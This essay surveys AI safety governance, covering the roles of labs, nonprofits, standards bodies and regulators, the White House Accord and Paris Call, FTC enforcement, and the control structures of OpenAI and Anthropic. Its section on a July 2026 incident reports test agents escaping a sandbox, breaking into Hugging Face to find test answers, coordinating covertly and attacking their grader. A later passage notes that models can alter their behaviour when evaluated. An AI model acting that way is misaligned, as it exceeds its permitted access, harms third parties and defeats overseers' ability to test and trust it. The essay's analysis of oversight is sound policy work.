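# Combining companies, nonprofits, standards bodies and regulators in AI safety governance

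## Four kinds of organisation and the tasks they could share

AI safety governance consists of the rules, checks and powers that people use to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It covers questions such as whether a company may release a model that could help someone build a weapon, who tests the model before release, and who can withdraw it afterwards. The main companies involved are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, which states which severe risks the lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

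Besides companies, three other kinds of organisation take part in AI safety governance. Nonprofits control some labs and test other labs' models. Standards bodies write technical rules. Regulators are public agencies that can make rules binding and punish those who break them. People in the field disagree about whether one of the four should do all the work or several should share it, and about how to divide it if they do.

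### What each kind knows and what it can compel

Staff at the lab that trained a model know it best. They have access to unreleased versions and run most of the evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A lab's managers can halt its training or cancel a release whenever they choose, but they can't do the same at a rival lab. The lab gets its money from investors and customers, and its managers answer to a board and usually, through the board, to investors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the financial pressure on labs with an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026.

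A nonprofit may have the right to choose a lab's directors, or it may test labs from outside, as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does. An evaluator is any outside organisation, nonprofit or commercial, that tests or audits labs. Evaluators can compare labs more easily than a lab's own employees can, but they see only what each lab agrees to show them. A nonprofit that appoints a lab's directors can replace them, but an evaluator can do little more than publish a warning. Donors or the labs themselves pay for this work, and the people in charge answer to their own boards and funders.

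Standards bodies know how to get engineers from competing firms to agree on a text. The largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a nonprofit network of national bodies, some independent of government and some state-owned. Its standards gain legal force only when a law, a contract or a regulator adopts them. Most of the industry experts who write them work for the companies that will use them. The public has to buy the standards. For their law-journal article *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) paid about 2,500 dollars for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. This may change in Europe, where the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that standards must be free to read if European law refers to them.

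Only a regulator can compel every lab in its territory. It can set binding rules, demand information or impose penalties, to the extent its legislature has given it those powers. Taxes or an industry levy fund it, and it answers to ministers, legislators and courts. Its staff usually know less about a given model than the lab does, and their authority ends at the border.

### The July 2026 incident

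Most proposals since the summer of 2026 respond to one accident. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards to see their full ability and ran them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Around 9 July, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox, moved through OpenAI's systems and reached the open internet. They inferred that the test answers might be on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke in between 11 and 13 July.

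OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent here is a model carrying out a long task on a computer without step-by-step direction. The law firm Holland & Knight puts the number of agents that escaped at roughly 1,200. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and they tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI said that no customer data or products were harmed.

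The order in which people found out matters as much for governance as the break-in itself. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then announced it on 16 July without yet knowing who was responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, in a post quoted by Henrys in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. Many outside experts instead guessed that a foreign government was responsible, according to Bailey (2026) in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic as early as May but did not understand what it meant.

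The response involved companies, nonprofits and public officials, none of whom had a settled role. OpenAI began a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, according to a company statement carried by Fortune (2026). It also engaged two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but METR's work was limited to a short list of specific questions and was not a full investigation of causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published its own assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel declined to estimate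 how likely a severe loss of control is, but said that halting these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. Its press notice, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may now concern the shared security of countries and not only how companies govern themselves.

### Six tasks and one difficult release

Governing a model involves at least six tasks: deciding how much risk is acceptable, writing technical rules, checking, reporting incidents, stopping or punishing, and hearing appeals. Suppose a lab is about to release a model that writes excellent software but also, in the lab's own tests, finds and exploits unknown flaws in common programs often enough to worry the testers.

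Someone has to decide how much extra hacking is tolerable in return for the model's benefits, some of which go to defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for example, safety filters blocked them because forensic work requires giving a model real attack code. Bailey reports that they turned to an open model from a Beijing company instead. The lab can make this decision, but it has a product to sell. An evaluator or a committee of engineers could propose a figure, but nobody has given them the right to accept a risk on behalf of the hospitals and banks that attackers might hit. Governments have that right but have mostly not used it. Hadfield and Clark find that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main US government framework specifies an acceptable level of risk.

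The next task is to write the rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed checkpoints tied to capability, which Holland & Knight illustrate with this same case: a model that can exploit software flaws on its own above a certain success rate must pass set safety certifications before the lab develops or releases it further. Someone must set that rate, choose the flaws, and decide how many attempts and which tools the model gets. The lab's engineers could do this within days, but they would be setting the threshold for their own model. A standards committee would bring in other firms' engineers but take far longer; the European standards process for AI began in May 2023, with completion expected in 2026. A regulator would probably have to borrow the engineers to do this.

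Checking AI labs raises a funding problem and a technical one. A lab that checks itself can overlook what it would rather not find. An outside evaluator is better placed, but a lab that pays the evaluator can also stop paying, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want all the labs to contribute to a pooled fund run by an independent body. Government inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on the labs for money. However, Rost (2026) stresses in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even complete access does not guarantee inspectors a true result.

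If the model does cause harm, the next task is to tell those who need to know. Each company saw only part of the July incident. Hugging Face saw an attacker it could not identify, and OpenAI, whose systems the attacker had come from, took about ten days to notice. Covino and colleagues write that US federal law does not require labs to report incidents involving models they use internally, and they judge that this incident probably also fell below the reporting thresholds of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The public therefore relied on the two companies to disclose it voluntarily. A single national regulator that collected reports would help, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that no one organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

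If the tests go badly and the release ought to stop, the lab can hold its own model back, as OpenAI paused some of its training after July, but a rival may then release a similar one. If the labs agree to hold back together, they risk breaking US competition law. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output, which the Sherman Act prohibits outright when competitors have no other purpose in making it. A court would view an agreement to fund safety research jointly very differently if each lab kept its own timetable. An evaluator can warn, and a certifier working to a published standard can refuse a certificate. A regulator with the right powers can block the release in its own country, provided its officials are willing to use them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern for years, but it never used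 its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Appeals get the least attention. The lab might want to contest a ban, and the people an attack would harm might want to contest a release. Rost's test of legitimate authority is whether those affected have a practical way to challenge a decision, have someone review it and get it overturned. A lab acting alone would hear complaints about itself. An evaluator has no tribunal to settle a disputed test result, and ISO's standards are not open to public comment. Courts can review a regulator's actions, but a judge who hears the case months after the release can do little about break-ins that have already happened.

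### Technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark trace much of this trouble to two deficits. The technical deficit is that laws and official frameworks tell developers to manage risk without saying how a system must perform. They contrast this with Canada's toy rules, under which a plush toy fails if its fabric, held at an angle of 45 degrees, ignites within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has an equivalent test for a "robust" or "fair" AI system, and legislators and officials struggle to write one as fast as the technology changes. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic hope that standards bodies will supply the detail, but so far those bodies have mostly supplied procedure. ISO's management standard for AI requires a business to adopt a policy, assess impacts and keep logs, but lets the business choose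 the objectives.

The democratic deficit appears when governments hand the choices to private committees anyway. Many AI rules settle conflicts between groups of people, and the engineers on these committees have no public mandate to do that. Hadfield and Clark do not think more open committees would solve the problem. They note that a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836 with little need for democratic oversight, because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by an algorithm, and societies normally leave such disputes to courts and regulators. Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators that governments license and companies must hire. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would presumably cover.

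Both deficits vary more than their labels suggest. China's standards administration, a state-authorised body, has published numerical tests for generative AI that require a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe these tests and add that the effect on quality and cost remains unknown. Governments can evidently produce technical rules if they organise for it, though the rules may not be good. The democratic objection is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Keeping a test agent inside its sandbox looks much like the boiler case, since hardly anyone would defend an escape, but releasing the hacking model in the example puts some people at risk for the benefit of others.

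### One overseer or several

One argument for making a single body responsible is that everyone knows whom to question if something goes wrong. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI and gives the highest mark for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, manufacturers must justify themselves to it, and it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. A single body also leaves fewer gaps in oversight. American states decide separately whether their courts may use risk-scoring software in sentencing, so nobody monitors the tools across states or collects their errors in a standard form. And if any of several overseers can approve a model, a lab can choose the most lenient one, and an overseer funded by fees has a reason to be lenient.

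Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgements, as the paper says. The agency earned its rating on mostly narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess, and it had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. It is uncertain whether a single regulator could do as well with frontier models.

Those who prefer several bodies argue that knowledge is scattered, as the hacking example showed. They add that overseers can check one another, and that a mistake by one need not bring down the rest. The sentencing tools also support their case, because states and courts act separately, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on institutions and AI, argues that many separate veto points make regulatory capture harder, where an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. It also argues that overlapping jurisdictions find workable local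 rules sooner. The paper presents both as expected advantages within a research agenda and has no measurements to support them.

Governance is polycentric when several formally independent decision-making centres each have some power over a shared problem and adjust to what the others do. Elinor Ostrom found such arrangements in the management of water supplies and fisheries, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that they may suit AI better than a hierarchy or a single point of control.

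Rosenbacke and colleagues write that different organisations already hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, but no structure connects them. The weeks after the Hugging Face attack fit that description. To work together, these organisations would need to settle who must inform whom and who makes the final decision. They would probably also need a public power as a backstop for when private oversight fails.

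These are all claims about how organisations behave under pressure. Labs, nonprofits and governments have tried or proposed enough arrangements since 2023 to test some of these claims, and nuclear power, aviation and financial audit have much longer records. We can compare arrangements across all these fields by asking six questions. Incident reporting falls under the third question because checkers cannot do much if they never hear about failures. Money has its own question because it can undo a checker's independence without any change to the formal rules.

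1. Who sets the acceptable risk?
2. Who writes the technical rules?
3. Who checks?
4. Who pays the checker?
5. Who can stop a model?
6. Where can someone appeal against a decision?

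## Voluntary pledges: the White House Accord and the Paris Call

AI companies governed themselves before anyone else governed them, and for the most capable models they still largely do. Rost describes the labs' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs these systems in practice, and as the weakest institutional design among the six arrangements in the comparison. In autumn 2026, governments tried to strengthen such commitments by signing them jointly with the companies.

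### What a safety framework commits a lab to

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. If evaluations detect a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before it uses or releases the model. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic scientific training build such a weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but under its framework the doubt was enough to trigger safeguards, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft and filters that block requests related to weapons.

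The lab that makes these promises also chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It can also rewrite the document, usually with only its own board's approval. Anthropic's framework had committed the company since 2023 to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment and put more weight on published risk reports and safety goals. It argued that if careful labs stop alone, less careful ones set the pace. Critics said the company gave up its best-known safety promise once competition made it hard to keep. Both arguments imply that a lab will struggle to keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that have not made it, which is a reason to collect promises from many labs at once.

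The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to state at what point a risk would become intolerable. Neither set of promises carried a penalty for companies that broke them.

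### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of every kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

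The Accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
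2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. For the lab whose new model is worryingly good at finding software flaws, an auditor could confirm that the monitoring caught every attempted break-in during testing. The lab could still release the model, because the Accord sets no limit on a model's hacking ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method. The lab chooses its auditor and presumably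 pays for the audit, which creates a conflict of interest.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the labs are also planning their own standards authority. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

The Accord gives its signatories little means of "policing each other", which Trump predicted they would do (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board committee, and no signatory gains a right to inspect another. Only the lab itself can stop a model. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout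 of a new model over safety concerns. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used the Accord to force that decision, and a person who objected to a release would have nowhere to appeal. A presidential order from June 2026 provides for federal review of models before release, but that review is also voluntary.

The Accord contained no dates. The companies agreed to some deadlines on 3 December, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists these deadlines from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about boards is weaker, since the companies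 only "will aim to", in the White House's words quoted by Reuters, have an independent board committee meet by the same January deadline to review compliance.

Oddly, the auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they would audit against, which each company writes for itself. An auditor that arrives early could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

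### How a moral promise could become a legal one

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. It could still acquire legal force if Congress or a state wrote its four layers into a statute, which the signatories accepted "may make sense" in time. A government department or a large customer could also put the layers into a contract with a lab and sue if the lab broke it.

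People harmed by a model could also cite the Accord in a negligence suit as evidence of the precautions the industry considers reasonable. A court need not treat industry practice as the measure of reasonable care, but if a company had ignored a promise it signed, the evidence could hurt its defense. Baker Botts reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

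Prosecutors may take the controls into account too. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on judging the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It emphasises limits on automated authority, continuing monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Although the guidance creates no new offence, prosecutors already consider compliance when they decide how to deal with corporate misconduct, so a company that did not apply its written controls could expect less leniency.

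The most direct way needs no new law and no injured plaintiff. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that break their own public promises, especially about privacy. Suppose a signatory sells its models to hospitals as "independently audited under the White House Accord" but never hires an auditor. A case would go roughly like this:

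1. The FTC investigates. It can issue civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, for documents and testimony.
2. It identifies a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably. "Independently audited" is either true or false. "Robust internal controls", the Accord's own phrase, is much harder to disprove.
3. It shows that the statement was material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose. The FTC generally presumes this for express claims, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.
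4. The commissioners vote to issue a complaint. The company can settle by accepting an order, or it can fight the case before an administrative judge, then before the commissioners, and finally in a federal appeals court.
5. The final order forbids the company to repeat the deception. It may also require a compliance programme with regular outside assessments.
6. If the company breaks the order, the government can seek civil penalties of more than 50,000 dollars for each violation.

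A first offence often costs a company little. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's quickest way of winning refunds for customers, and the remaining one requires proof that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The sums are larger once a company is under an FTC order. Facebook, whose parent company Meta signed the Accord, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

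An FTC order would not normally stop a dangerous model. The agency has made companies delete AI models, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but Everalbum had built its models from the photos of users it had misled about face recognition. A lab that failed to hire an auditor would more likely just have to stop claiming it had one.

Companies can also protect themselves by wording promises carefully. A promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting is very hard to break. A lab that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its framework, is much safer legally than one that leaves the promise on its website. A promise to a president is also not obviously a claim to customers, though the FTC has some support in the Accord's text, where the signatories wrote that every company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the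 public".

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, and in October it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. It also planned to seek testimony from both companies' top executives.

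The agency may be able to act even when a company has broken no promise, because it can also pursue unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A lab whose agents broke into a customer's systems might fall under that rule.

Further demands were to go to outside parties, which CBS News describes as third-party organisations and Engadget as third-party AI companies. Neither names them, so it is unclear whether they include evaluators such as METR. An evaluator's files could show what a lab knew about a model when it called the model safe. But labs might show evaluators less if they expected a regulator to read the files.

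Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended its meeting with the companies on 3 December. He therefore helped set the milestones and would have a vote on whether a company that missed one had deceived the public. Baker Botts reports that Ferguson has promised to enforce existing law strictly but has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The states can also act without the FTC, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law.

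### The Paris Call

The Accord binds American companies, though only morally, to commitments they made at the White House. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a wider declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, at France's initiative. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as first-day signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists four civil-society bodies and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

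The US and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit. Nvidia and SpaceX are on neither list. OpenAI and Anthropic are thus the only companies that signed both documents, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call.

The Paris signatories gave public authorities a role that the Accord leaves out. They promised to comply with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This lets governments decide how much risk is acceptable, but it only has an effect where a government has set or recognised a standard, and most have not. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down a model, including during training and internal use, which would cover a case like the July incident. Governments promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and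 all sides agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

The wording is looser where a promise might be harder to keep. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a lab that already works with an evaluator could comply without changing anything. On incidents, the signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning. In the detailed terms, they only recognise the value of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and no signatory takes on a specific duty to report an incident. Under these terms Hugging Face, which signed, would have had no firmer right in July to learn whose agents had attacked it.

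Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, raised a common objection to voluntary pledges in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Martin-Bariteau had nothing against the declaration's contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up. For American signatories, at least, the FTC could in principle treat a promise made in Paris the same way as one made in Washington.

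### Speed and its price

The best argument for pledges is speed. Six rival companies agreed on the Accord within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the standards that the European Commission requested in 2023 to support the AI Act were expected to take until 2026. Companies can also change a pledge as quickly as they made it, which lets them keep up with the technology but also lets them weaken promises that become inconvenient. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that several layers of audit and review at every major American lab should give people more confidence in the technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the intention was to balance room for innovation with regulation.

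Supporters can also present a pledge as a draft for later law, and there is some evidence for this. Companies promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks, and Crowell & Moring now describes a wave of state laws that require transparency plans. The firm also finds many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. But several states had legislated before the Accord, so its drafters may have borrowed from existing law at least as much as they influenced later law. NPR also notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the Accord's measures.

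Critics mainly complain that a company can sign without giving much up. The Accord sets no standard for models to meet and no penalty for missing one. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called instead for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs, whose harms fall on the public. A pledge does little to change that race if a signatory that spends months on safety can lose customers to one that does the minimum.

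The December milestones address part of this criticism, since a company either has or has not hired an auditor by the 31st. A company that misses the deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps a question from the FTC, but one that hires a lenient auditor has still kept its promise.

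## Nonprofit control of companies: OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

The board committees that companies promised under the Accord are part of boards that investors usually elect. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried letting people with no duty to investors choose the directors instead. At OpenAI, a charity now called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board. At Anthropic, five trustees with no financial stake in the company have the right to elect most of the board.

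### Charities, public benefit corporations and the right to appoint directors

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its money and powers for the purpose in its founding certificate. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so a state official does it for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities that hold assets there, wherever they are incorporated. A charity's directors can sometimes sue as well, and occasionally a donor can.

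A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate. This duty protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it does much less to force them to, since a board that weighs all three and then chooses profit has usually met its legal duty. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A hospital attacked by the company's model would need some other legal claim. Anthropic has explained that PBC status alone doesn't make directors accountable to the public, which is why it added a trust.

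The right to appoint directors gives the holder a slower kind of power. A board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe their duties to the company, so whoever appoints them can't tell them how to vote but can replace them if they vote badly.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, and investors had no vote. Altman returned within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from employees who held valuable equity. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Two of the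 directors who had voted to dismiss Altman resigned.

No one legally overruled OpenAI's board. It could have held firm and kept control of the company, but nearly all the staff would have left and probably continued building the same models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit appointed the directors.

The episode is limited evidence of how staff would respond to a board's safety decision, though. The board gave the staff almost no explanation, and a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety. Directors who could point to an alarming test result might have kept more of the staff's support.

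### The conditions that two attorneys general set

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, hired an independent financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the nonprofit's mission.

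The foundation's stake in the new company was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Its control doesn't depend on the size of that stake. It comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the main safeguards:

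- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that PBC law normally asks for.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over what the company does on safety.
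- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and send the foundation the bill.
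- The company's senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter if asked, and members of the foundation's board do so twice a year.

If OpenAI's managers wanted to release the model from the earlier example, which is worryingly good at finding software flaws, the committee could refuse even if the model's test results fell just inside the company's thresholds. The company's directors could not lawfully object that a delay would lose customers, and investors could not vote the committee out. These protections are stronger than anything the Accord's signatories promised.

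But the foundation's board could weaken the committee. It chooses the committee's members and can change its powers, as long as it warns the attorney general about material changes. Most of the foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board, since only two had to be off it within the first year. To address this overlap, the memorandum provides for annual training on the directors' duties, which the company's own compliance chief helps to teach. The foundation's board may even give up the Class N shares.

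The committee also has a financial reason not to halt a major product. Most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so a halt would shrink the charity's endowment. OpenAI would also still have large bills to pay during a pause. Fortune (2025) reports that it contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft as part of the restructuring.

The attorneys general could intervene, but they receive notice of changes to the structure, not of model releases. They might not learn of a dispute over a dangerous model until the next quarterly meeting. The 21 days' notice also does not give them a veto. If OpenAI broke the agreement, California would have to take the company to San Francisco Superior Court.

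Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is arguably such evidence, but it does little to answer his complaint because the nonprofit lost.

### Musk's lawsuit and the committee's record

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab, sued it in 2024 for breach of charitable trust. By the time of the trial in Oakland, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, missing the limits of three years for breach of charitable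 trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, and SFist reports that an antitrust part of the case remained unresolved.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but the case did show how hard it is for a private person to enforce that purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years, and a donor who waits to be sure what the steps add up to may miss the deadline to sue. Suing promptly may not work either, because the court may be unwilling to act before public officials do. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, as deeply hesitant to undo the attorneys general's work. When Musk had earlier asked for an order to stop the conversion,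 she called such orders "extraordinary and rarely granted". It is therefore mainly the attorneys general who can hold the foundation to its mission.

There is less evidence of how the foundation has used its new powers. The safety committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a model in September 2026, but the California memorandum doesn't require it to disclose whether the committee or the managers made such a decision. It requires only an annual public report on progress towards the mission. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and they would rather a lab admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process. The committee's power to halt a release is well documented, but it remains unproven by that standard.

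### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Their company was already a PBC with a plan for a trust when Altman was dismissed. Worried investors and clients called that weekend, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. One reason is that the trust can't dismiss a chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can only elect and remove certain directors, who could then act. Under the prospectus, the trust also has no power to halt a model. To keep the flaw-finding model off the market against the managers' wishes, the trustees would have to hear about it and persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to win a board vote before the release date.

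The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee. They hold Class T stock, which pays nothing and exists to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which the trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three.

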